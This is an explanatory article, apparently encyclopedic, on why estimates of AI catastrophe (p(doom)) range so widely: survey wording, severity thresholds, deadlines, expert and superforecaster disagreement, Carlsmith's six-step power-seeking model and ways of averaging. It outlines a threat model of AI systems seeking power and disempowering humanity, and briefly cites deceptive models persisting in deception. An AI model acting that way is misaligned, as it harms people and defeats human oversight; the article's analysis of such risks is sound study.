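# Wide probability ranges for AI catastrophe, and whether any forecast of it beats a coin toss

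## What AI risk estimates and their ranges mean

An AI risk estimate is the probability someone gives to artificial intelligence causing harm on a very large scale. People in the AI industry usually call this p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Some estimates cover any AI catastrophe, from mass death or vast economic damage up to extinction. Others cover only existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects.

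Published estimates of p(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe, range from zero to near certainty. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay critical of making such estimates, lists the investor Marc Andreessen at 0%, the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at around 10–20%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, at roughly 95–100%. Many people outside the field first encountered these numbers in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Scribner reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that questions about p(doom) soon increased. Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" in a BBC interview but also said that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", a remark Harford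 quotes with approval in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026).

Does such a wide range matter for what anyone should do, or would the same precautions make sense at 3% and at 30%? And could anyone show that a forecast of AI catastrophe beats a coin toss? Forecasters usually earn trust by doing better than some simple rule, and a coin toss, which amounts to answering 50% every time, is about the simplest.

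### The parts of a risk question

A risk question has an event, a threshold of severity and a deadline, and often a condition, such as "if advanced AI is built". Changing any of these changes the estimate, sometimes enormously, even when the forecaster's views about AI stay the same.

In May and June 2026, the organizers of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey, asked AI experts several versions of one question. The table starts from one version and changes one part at a time. It shows the median answer to each version, which is the middle answer when all are put in order. The figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

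| Version of the question | Median expert |
|---|---|
| AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, by 2050 | 2% |
| The same, by 2030 | 0.3% |
| The same, by 2100 | 5% |
| The same, by 2050, if AI progress up to 2030 is slow | 1% |
| The same, by 2050, if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid | 5% |
| The same death toll by 2050, from any cause | 4.2% |
| An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, by 2050 | 62% |

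The estimates depend most on the severity threshold. The same panel thinks an AI disaster is more likely than not and an AI catastrophe on the scale of a tenth of humanity is very unlikely, so a journalist could write an alarming or a reassuring headline depending on which row they chose. The deadline also matters, but a later one can never lower the probability, because a catastrophe that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2100.

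People quoting an estimate leave out its conditions more often than any other part. In the survey, "slow" meant a world where AI is merely a capable assistant, and "rapid" meant one where it can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The answer without any condition falls between the answers for those two worlds, as it should, since nobody knows which is coming. The condition "if advanced AI is built" also changes the number. Suppose someone gives catastrophe a 30% chance if such AI arrives this century, gives its arrival a 50% chance, and thinks lesser AI adds no risk of its own. Without the condition, that person should answer 15%, so two people who quote 30% and 15% can hold the same view.

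Some estimates depend on conditions that are never stated. One person might say 2% because they expect governments to step in before AI becomes dangerous, while another with the same view of the technology might say 40%, assuming that nobody will step in. Assumptions about precautions changed the answers in a survey for MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, in which 272 experts rated 24 risks. The experts gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. When they assumed "pragmatic mitigations", only five risks stayed above 10%, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a report on the same study.

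More details get lost or changed when other people repeat an estimate. The MIT study's threshold was a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm, so an outcome could qualify without killing anyone. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes the harm as one "that could kill millions". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but a few lines later gives the deadline as 2030, which cuts the period by more than half.

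The event being forecast must be defined just as carefully. A person who expects AI to kill nearly everyone but leave a few thousand survivors can truthfully give extinction a probability near zero. Even narrow questions have borderline cases. The experts in the 2026 panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count because the models had already been released.

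### Three things that people call a wide range

Suppose that everyone does answer the same question. A "wide range" can still be any of three things.

A range may be a spread of single probabilities given by different forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a dashboard on which four leading AI models estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity. For 2050, the institute reported one estimate from each model, ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%. A spread measures disagreement, which is a poor guide to how unsure each forecaster is. Andreessen's 0% and Yudkowsky's near 100% make almost the widest possible spread, yet neither estimate leaves much room for doubt. Sometimes a group agrees on 5% even though every member is privately very unsure.

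A range may be one forecaster's lower and upper bounds for a single probability. The Future Fund, a philanthropic body that ran an essay contest on the future of AI, used error bars of 7% to 35%. Bates, a contest entrant, considered these far too high in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*.

A range may also be an interval on a quantity, such as a date. On the question about government restrictions, the median expert gave 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034, which puts half of the probability between 2028 and 2034. This kind of range is the easiest to understand and check, because a restriction will either arrive in a particular year or never arrive, and anyone can then see whether it came within the interval. If a forecaster gives many such intervals, about half of them should contain the true value.

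No measurement will ever show whether the true probability lies within the Future Fund's range of 7% to 35%. Separating two reasons for being unsure helps explain what such a range could mean.

### Randomness and ignorance

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains the difference with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. The other three could have anything on them. If someone rolls the die, what are the chances of a star?

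That depends on what the person asking wants to know:

- How likely is a star? One in three of the faces you have seen has one, so 1/3 is a reasonable answer.
- How confident does your evidence entitle you to be that a star will come up? You know of one star among six faces, which gives 1/6.
- How far is a star possible, given what you know? Only two faces are certainly blank. The remaining four could all have stars, so the answer is 4/6.

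The die involves two kinds of uncertainty. Which face lands upward is random, and no amount of study will remove that uncertainty, which risk analysts call "aleatoric". Not knowing what is on the hidden faces is ignorance, or "epistemic" uncertainty, and it shrinks as soon as somebody turns the die over. Once you have seen all six faces, the three answers become one number. Lohn calls the 1/6 answer Belief and the 4/6 answer Plausibility, terms from a branch of mathematics that distinguishes them from probability.

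The middle answer is less certain than it looks, because it assumes that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones. A second observer might treat each hidden face as equally likely to be starred or blank. That observer would count one star plus half a star for each of the three hidden faces, which gives 2.5/6, or about 42%. Both observers have the same evidence, and neither has made an arithmetic mistake. Some of the spread in AI risk estimates could come from similar differences in assumptions.

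Uncertainty about a risk can come from randomness or from ignorance. Cyber intrusions are common enough for analysts to collect statistics on them, so much of the remaining uncertainty is due to randomness. Lohn argues that ignorance dominates for AI catastrophe. There is evidence, based on measured frequency, that models that have begun to deceive continue to do so 85% of the time, but when a model would start to deceive and how society would respond are unknown. An expert may say 25% with nearly complete knowledge or with almost none, so a single probability does not show how much of the uncertainty comes from ignorance and how much from randomness.

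### What "5%, between 1% and 30%" can mean

In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish death records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. That is an objective probability, a frequency that anyone could recount from the same records. No such records exist for an AI catastrophe by 2050, which will happen once or not at all, and the outcome alone won't show whether 5% was the right probability.

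The 5% is a subjective probability, which measures how confident a person is, given what he or she knows. Philosophers and decision theorists have long used such numbers to model opinion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes. The rules of probability require a person's probabilities to be consistent with one another (5% for catastrophe means 95% for none) and, on the usual view, require little else. A large set of these probabilities can still be checked against outcomes. If a forecaster gives 5% to hundreds of different events, about one in twenty should happen.

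One good reading of the 1% and the 30% is that they show where the 5% estimate could move with more information. In the die example, the observer who answers 1/3 can add "between 1/6 and 4/6", because the chance of a star would be 1/6 if all the hidden faces proved blank and 4/6 if all were starred. Similarly, a forecaster may think the risk is 1% if today's safety methods carry over to much stronger AI and 30% if they break down. A forecaster who then says 5% overall is giving about 86% probability to the first case and 14% to the second, since 0.86 × 1% + 0.14 × 30% is roughly 5%. Bates reasons along these lines when he concludes that we more probably than not live in a world where the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is below 3%.

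An interval can also mean that a forecaster won't commit to a single probability. Offered a ticket that pays a dollar if catastrophe comes, a forecaster might buy it for 1 cent or less, sell it for 30 cents or more, and decline to trade at any price in between. For this person, 5% is at most a favorite among numbers that all seem defensible. If the catastrophe were extinction, the bet could not be settled, because nobody would be left to pay or collect. Similarly, a bet cannot reveal a person's probability for an event that nobody can verify, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* take this to show that the betting interpretation is incomplete.

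Some people who write "between 1% and 30%" probably just mean that sensible colleagues have given estimates in that range. This is a spread of different people's estimates, but it is written the same way as the other kinds of range, so a reader has to ask which one is meant.

### Guesses, and decisions that imply them

Skeptics think this gives the estimates too much credit. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the estimates are speculation presented as measurement. The Cosmos Institute essay goes further and holds that no outcome could prove them wrong. Someone with a p(doom) of 30% can point to the 70% if AI goes well and to the 30% if it goes badly. There is also no agreed reference class, meaning a group of past cases from which to take a rate. AI-caused extinction could count as a new technology going wrong, a species-level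 catastrophe or an unprecedented change in the nature of intelligence, and each description suggests a different number.

The first complaint, on its own, would also discredit a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. Weather forecasts can be tested against the outcomes of many days, and the essay accepts that superforecasters, people with top records on short-range questions that are usually geopolitical, can be tested in a similar way. The essay's second complaint is stronger, because forecasts of AI extinction have no such set of outcomes to be tested against.

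The standard reply is that people have to act anyway, and their actions assume odds even if no one states them. *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, argues for giving probabilities to events that never repeat. Alexander points out that space agencies would want to act differently at a 5% chance of reaching Mars than at a 25% chance, though the word "unlikely" covers both. He also responds to the complaint that a probability does not show how much the person giving it knows, saying that it does not have to.

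A decision about a precaution can imply a probability even when nobody states one. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a loss of $1 trillion. On average it pays for itself if the chance of the loss is above 0.1%, so a government that understands this and still declines is behaving as if the chance were lower. Gowers (2026) reasons in a similar way in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, though he says he does not know how worried to be. He writes that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. This calculation holds whether the total risk is 2% or 40%, but it requires a guess at how much difference mathematicians can make, and that guess is no firmer than a p(doom).

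In answer to this reply, the Cosmos Institute points out that governments pay for pandemic preparedness without a headline probability of the next pandemic. They fund a mixture of approaches, prefer steps that are easy to reverse, and wait for observable milestones before they commit more. This is sound practice, but these decisions still imply odds, if only loosely. Paying for the $1 billion precaution shows only that a government puts the risk above 0.1%, which is consistent with every estimate from 1% to 30%. If the precaution cost $100 billion, the threshold would rise to 10%, which is inside that range, and the width of the range would matter a great deal.

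None of this makes a forecast accurate. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose forecasting studies showed how rarely anyone held pundits to account, dealt with vague predictions by defining the outcome objectively, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford observes that for the death of all humans this is "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic". Forecasters can practice on other questions, and AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary ones, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) treats as an open problem how fast that success declines on less familiar kinds of questions. Beating a coin toss is also easier than it sounds. If 2030 arrives without a catastrophe, forecasts of 1% and one in a million will both have beaten it, and we still won't know which forecaster understood the risk.

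## How far apart the published estimates are

The highest and lowest estimates of AI risk come from individuals, few of whom were answering a fully specified question. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put the probability of doom at 99.99%. Scribner reports that Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, considers any number a wild guess and says only that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two more estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the probability of extinction at about 50% and gave no deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams's higher number does not show that he is more worried than Irving, because it depends on that assumption.

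### What Amodei's 25% referred to

At a conference in September 2025, an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, for his p(doom). He said that he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). He named no deadline or death toll. The two numbers add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a mediocre future, so the 25% may include outcomes much milder than extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes a little more specific estimate from him, a 10–25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization".

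In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute described Amodei's 25% as the chance of human extinction within a few decades, and contrasted it with its expert panel's 2% by 2050. The panel's question specified a death toll and a deadline, but Amodei's answer included neither, so the contrast does not show that he is twelve times as worried as the median expert.

### The survey of AI researchers

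People in a survey at least answer the same question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported what was then the largest survey of AI researchers. The survey went out in October 2023 to people who had published the year before at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, replied. Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions, and 1,321 answered one about the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

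The survey's median answer was 5%, but a minority of very high answers pulled the mean up to 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), which compared AI models' answers with the survey's. The median was also 5% in 2022, when only 149 researchers answered the question.

Other respondents received one of two variants. One added "within the next 100 years", which barely changed the answers (median 5%, mean 14.4%), so most people seem to have been thinking of the coming century already. The other asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. This is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet the median rose to 10% and the mean to 19.4%. With 661 people answering, chance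 probably doesn't explain the increase. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine, which would mean that many respondents had no settled estimate.

Members of the public are even easier to sway. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a million-fold depending on the form of the question. The graduates gave much lower answers when the question included the odds of some rare events as examples. Grace and colleagues think expertise and training in numbers may protect AI researchers from an effect of this size.

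### The 2022 tournament and the 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, asking 169 superforecasters and experts to estimate threats to humanity up to 2100. The participants worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their forecasts over four stages. Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so on the distant questions the organizers rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers, a method called reciprocal scoring.

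The tournament counted AI as causing extinction if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive. Hadshar and the institute reported that the median estimate of this risk by 2100 was 3% among 29 AI experts and 0.38% among 88 superforecasters, an eightfold gap. For 2030, the medians were 0.02% and 0.0001%, a 200-fold gap.

The experts also disagreed among themselves. The five with the best reciprocal scores had a median of 0.24%, below the median for all superforecasters. This may mean that better forecasters were less worried, but a good score may also partly measure how well someone knows the superforecasters' opinions. Superforecasters outscored experts mainly by predicting one another, and they are a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts.

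The institute also asked about a lower threshold, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years because of AI. It used this threshold again in 2026 with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy when *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) described it. The medians can therefore go side by side:

| Who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
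|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts, 2026 panel | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

The later experts were less worried than the earlier ones, even though AI advanced quickly between 2022 and 2026, but they were also different people. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that about 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long regarded AI as a leading threat to humanity, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The table therefore can't show whether experts in general have become less worried.

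### Months of argument

Few participants changed their minds during the tournament, although the institute offered money for persuading others. Some later blamed the format. One recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time the details had faded from memory. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe a second attempt, in which argument had a better chance of changing minds. In April and May 2023 they brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly. Eleven were skeptics, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts, who had put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven, the concerned group, were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and the organizers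 expected them to give more than 10%. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median member of the concerned group spent 31. Participants debated on a forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side. The two had to summarize each other's views.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. Over the eight weeks, the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Lohn cites the medians from before the debate, whereas the study's abstract gives those from after it.

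The skeptics had little to do with even the small change in the concerned group. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. At the end, the highest estimate among the skeptics was 2%, below the concerned group's lowest estimate of 2.4%.

### Which estimates can be compared

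| Who answered | Event caused by AI | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
| 29 AI experts, 2022 tournament | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 3% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 0.38% |
| 11 concerned participants, 2023 | Extinction or a million-year collapse | 2100 | 20% |
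| 11 skeptics, 2023 | Extinction or a million-year collapse | 2100 | 0.12% |

The gap between the two groups in the tournament is a real disagreement, because both answered the same question at the same time. So is the gap between the concerned participants and the skeptics. The researchers' 5% and the superforecasters' 0.38%, however, are answers to different questions, because the researchers could count disempowerment and had no deadline. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the 2023 debate thought extinction perhaps a fifth as likely as an extremely bad outcome from AI. Someone with that view could consistently answer 5% to the researchers' question and 1% to the tournament's.

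Lower thresholds of harm produce even larger differences. In the MIT study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI's "dangerous capabilities" by 2030 at 21.5% if organizations and governments add no new safeguards. That is about 70 times the 2026 panel's 0.3% for an AI catastrophe by the same year. But financial losses alone could meet the MIT study's threshold, whereas the panel's requires roughly 800 million deaths.

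The choice of respondents can matter as much as the definition. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a public event at Harvard, which asked nearly the same question Grace and colleagues had asked AI researchers. The median answer was between 40% and 60%. People who come to an event about AI risk are probably more worried about it than most, but the result may also reflect the word "unimpeded", which the organizers added to the question, and advances in AI during the two years between the surveys.

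The organizers of the 2023 debate picked participants who disagreed with each other. The resulting estimates of 20% and 0.12% are good evidence that informed people can be very far apart, but they don't show how many people hold either view.

### What the two sides disagreed about

Ignorance of the arguments is a poor explanation for the skeptics' low estimates. They read a series of essays on the case for AI risk, and most of them attended sessions with specialists from DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Afterward, the skeptics' median had risen by only 0.02 percentage points. Specialists also disagree with one another, with the researchers' estimates ranging from 0% to 70%. In that survey, people who had thought a lot about the question had a median of 9%, against 5% for people who had thought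 little about it, but some of them may have thought about it because they were already worried.

Expectations about how fast the world will change explain more. Both sides thought AI would very probably surpass human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 (the median probabilities were 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned group). But the median member of the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median skeptic expected this by 2450.

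Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including a halving of the population and very low well-being. The two groups nearly agreed on this question, with medians of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. Another question kept the 2100 deadline but asked about a milder outcome, AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period, and the medians were still 32% and 1%. The longer period therefore probably explains more of the near-agreement than the milder outcomes do.

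Disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive seems to explain only part of the gap between the superforecasters and the AI experts. After the tournament, the organizers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labor, arrives by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

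Rosenberg and colleagues connect much of the remaining disagreement to general outlook. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group thought more about the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. It also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the skeptics doubted that such arguments help much in forecasting and wanted to see dangerous behavior in real AI systems. This explanation fits what the participants wrote, but the study did not test whether people who trust long arguments forecast better or worse. In the tournament, people with high estimates for AI also tended to have high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, which is some indirect evidence that part of the disagreement comes from general outlook rather than views about AI.

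Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that it would be puzzling for months of discussion in the tournament to change so little if participants had been weighing evidence methodically. It is less puzzling if they were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, with little risk of soon being proved wrong. Karger and colleagues point out that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and that they overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. The extreme forecasts are weak evidence of bias, because people who sincerely disagree only about what happens once AI surpasses humans would produce the same pattern. The mistakes about other people's forecasts are harder to explain that way.

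## How risk models produce wide ranges

Some people estimate p(doom) by judging the whole question at once. Others build a risk model by splitting the question into smaller ones, estimating an answer to each and combining the estimates arithmetically. A model makes it easier to see where two people disagree, but it can also turn moderate disagreements about the parts into very large ones about the total.

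### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes six steps that together would amount to an existential catastrophe by 2070. In this scenario, people build AI systems that seek power over humans and then lose control of them. Each probability in the table assumes all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that makes plans, understands how power works and beats the best humans at tasks such as science or military strategy | 65% |
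| There are strong incentives to build such AI | 80% |
| AI that would never seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that would, but that looks attractive enough to use | 40% |
| Some of the AI in use does seek power, causing more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

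The product of the six probabilities is about 5%. Multiplying them is valid even though the steps are related, because each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The 40% in the fifth row, for example, applies only if AI has already caused a trillion dollars of damage.

Carlsmith put little trust in the 5% estimate. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. The product ranged from about 1% when he used low numbers at every step to about 40% when he used high ones. Because the steps are multiplied, a less than twofold difference at each one is enough to produce a forty-fold range. For example, six steps of 46% multiply to about 1%, and six steps of 86% multiply to about 40%.

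In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He announced this without giving new numbers for the steps, but small changes would have been enough. With 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% for the first five steps, the product is just over 10%.

### A toy model

Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps, and the probability of each is either 20% or 80%. You consider the two values equally likely, and learning one step's value wouldn't change your estimates of the others. That makes 64 equally likely combinations.

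| Steps at 80% | Combinations | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.006% |
| One | 6 | 0.03% |
| Two | 15 | 0.1% |
| Three | 20 | 0.4% |
| Four | 15 | 1.6% |
| Five | 6 | 6.6% |
| Six | 1 | 26% |

The highest result is about 4,000 times the lowest, although no single step varies by more than a factor of four. The median is 0.4%, but the mean is 1.6% because a few combinations give much higher results than the rest. The seven combinations with at least five high steps are 11% of the total but contribute about two-thirds of the mean. More generally, as the pseudonymous blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, multiplying many numbers with independent errors tends to give a lognormal distribution, in which values spread over many orders of magnitude.

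Now suppose that the six values are all high or all low together, perhaps because they all depend on how hard advanced AI is to control. The probability of catastrophe is then either 26% or 0.006%. The mean is 13%, more than eight times what it was before, even though nothing about any single step has changed. Carlsmith's conditional probabilities don't remove this problem, because someone whose general optimism leads them to set one too low has probably set the others too low as well.

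### Averaging 0.12% and 20%

It is unclear whether the mean or the median should represent such a range, and a similar problem comes up when people disagree. In the 2023 debate over AI risk, the skeptics' median ended at 0.12% and the concerned group's at 20%, which gives an arithmetic mean of 10.1%.

Forecasters often use a different average, the geometric mean of odds. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 20% is odds of 0.25 and 0.12% is odds of about 0.0012. Multiplying these and taking the square root gives odds of 0.0173, or a probability of 1.7%.

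Taking the arithmetic mean amounts to assuming that one side is right about the world and that both sides are equally likely to be right. The exact value of the lower number then hardly matters, since the mean would still be 10% if the skeptics had answered one in a billion. The weights matter much more. Someone who thought the skeptics were 90% likely to be right would get 2.1%.

The geometric mean of odds suits forecasters of similar skill who each have part of the evidence. It gives very low numbers far more influence than the arithmetic mean does. An answer of one in a billion from the skeptics would lower the result to 0.0016%, and an answer of 0% would make it zero, whatever anyone else thought. Supporters of this rule point to two large comparisons in which it did better than the arithmetic mean and the median. It also treats new evidence consistently, because if a discovery quadruples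 everyone's odds, the pooled odds quadruple too.

At least one supporter still recommends the arithmetic mean for combining models whose assumptions exclude each other. The two groups in the debate disagreed about how fast the world changes and how much to trust long theoretical arguments, so their views look more like rival models than complementary parts of one model. This favors the arithmetic mean, but neither rule justifies giving the two groups equal weight.

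### How Bates arrived at 1.6%

Bates's contest essay has both problems, since it multiplies uncertain steps and pools different people's answers. Bates asked 42 readers of three online communities interested in AI risk for their probabilities on a version of Carlsmith's steps, without the 2070 deadline. A computer then picked one person's answer to the first step, another's to the second and so on, multiplied them, and repeated this 5,000 times. The method came from work on why nobody has found signs of alien life, another question people had tried to answer by multiplying very uncertain numbers.

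The risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI was below 3% in about half of the runs and at least 50% in about 5% of them. The geometric mean of odds over all the runs was 1.6%, which became the essay's headline figure. The arithmetic mean was 9.65%.

Readers objected that the arithmetic mean is the right summary, and so the probability to act on. Suppose you toss a fair coin to choose between two bags of 100 balls, one with 1 black ball and the other with 49, and then draw a ball. If you play many times, you will draw a black ball 25% of the time, which is the arithmetic mean of 1% and 49%. The geometric mean of odds gives 9%, and you would lose money by betting as if that were the chance.

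Bates's own results also show that the overall probability cannot be 1.6%. The risk was above 35% in about 7.6% of the runs. Even if it were zero in all the others, the overall probability would be at least 0.076 × 35%, or about 2.7%.

Bates argued that the runs resemble forecasts, for which the geometric mean of odds is a sensible default. But a typical run isn't any one person's forecast, because it takes each step from a different person. The essay also describes the runs as worlds we might be living in, and the probability of an event across possible worlds is the arithmetic mean of its probabilities in those worlds. The objection to the 1.6% therefore holds, but it doesn't affect what Bates considered the main point, that a middling average can hide many low-risk cases and a few terrible ones.

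The 9.65% estimate also has a weakness, because mixing different people's answers treats the steps as independent. When Bates multiplied each person's own answers, the arithmetic mean rose to about 17.3% and the geometric mean of odds to 2.3%. Missing answers may explain some of the difference, but most of it probably arises because, as in the toy model, people who are pessimistic about one step are often pessimistic about the next. The 1.6% estimate also depended heavily on a few extreme answers, and rose to about 7% when Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of answers to each question. The same small survey can therefore produce estimates from 1.6% to about 17%, depending on the calculation method.

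### Does splitting a question lower the answer?

Some critics think that multi-step models are biased toward low answers, an error that Yudkowsky calls the "multiple stage fallacy". People are reluctant to give very high probabilities, and even ten steps at 90% multiply to only 35%. They may also give later steps too low a probability because they struggle to fully imagine that the earlier ones have happened. A catastrophe may also happen without one of the steps. Carlsmith agrees with this last point. He treats his 5% as a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking AI that doesn't fit his steps.

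In 2015, for example, the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He got this figure by dividing the contest into six stages and assuming that Trump had a 50% chance of surviving each. Trump won, and titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was to ignore the correlation between stages, since a candidate who gets through the first few is probably stronger than he looked. Trump's win alone doesn't show that 2% was wrong, but Silver later accepted that it was far too low.

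But some events do need several things to happen, and judging them all at once hides this. Forecasters who ignored the stages of a campaign would have overrated earlier outsiders who briefly did well, such as Herman Cain. Carlsmith also tried a shorter version of his argument, with three steps at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is only weak evidence that the number of steps doesn't matter, because he already knew the longer version's answer and was trying to be consistent with it.

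The bias can also run in the other direction. Suppose humanity avoids catastrophe only if six precautions all work, and each has an 80% chance of working. The chance that all six work is then 26%, so the chance of catastrophe is 74%. One reader of Bates's essay predicted that a survey based on a model like this would produce much higher risk estimates that would be just as unreliable. An outcome tends to look unlikely when a modeler describes it as needing many steps.

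### When the model is wrong

A missing route to catastrophe is a flaw in the model itself, and no amount of care over the individual steps will correct it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to allow for such flaws. Let X be the catastrophe and A the possibility that the model's argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

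A risk model gives only the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that probability is 0.1%, you are 90% sure the argument is sound, and you would put the risk at 10% if it isn't. The total risk is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.09%. This is about eleven times the model's figure, and over nine-tenths of it comes from the case in which the argument is unsound.

A 10% chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study that found flaws in about 11% of the statistical results in papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, mostly from slips in rounding or copying. A model of AI catastrophe could contain similar slips and also be wrong about how AI or society works.

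When a model's answer is close to zero, a flaw in the model could mean that the true risk is much higher, but it could be only slightly lower. The correction matters much less for larger numbers. If the model's answer had been 20%, the same doubts would have changed it only to 19%.

The total depends heavily on the 10% risk assumed for the case where the model fails, which is itself a guess. If that risk were 1%, the total would be 0.19% instead of 1.09%. Allowing for model error gives a reason to distrust a very low estimate, but doesn't produce a reliable number to replace it. A second, independent argument for the low estimate would help, because both arguments would have to be wrong for the estimate to lose its support.

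This undermines the low end of the ranges that multi-step models produce. Some of Bates's runs gave probabilities of around one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that the six steps leave out something important, and the risk in that case is 10%, the total rises to about 0.1%, a thousand times as high, while the high end of the range barely changes.

### Risk models since 2025

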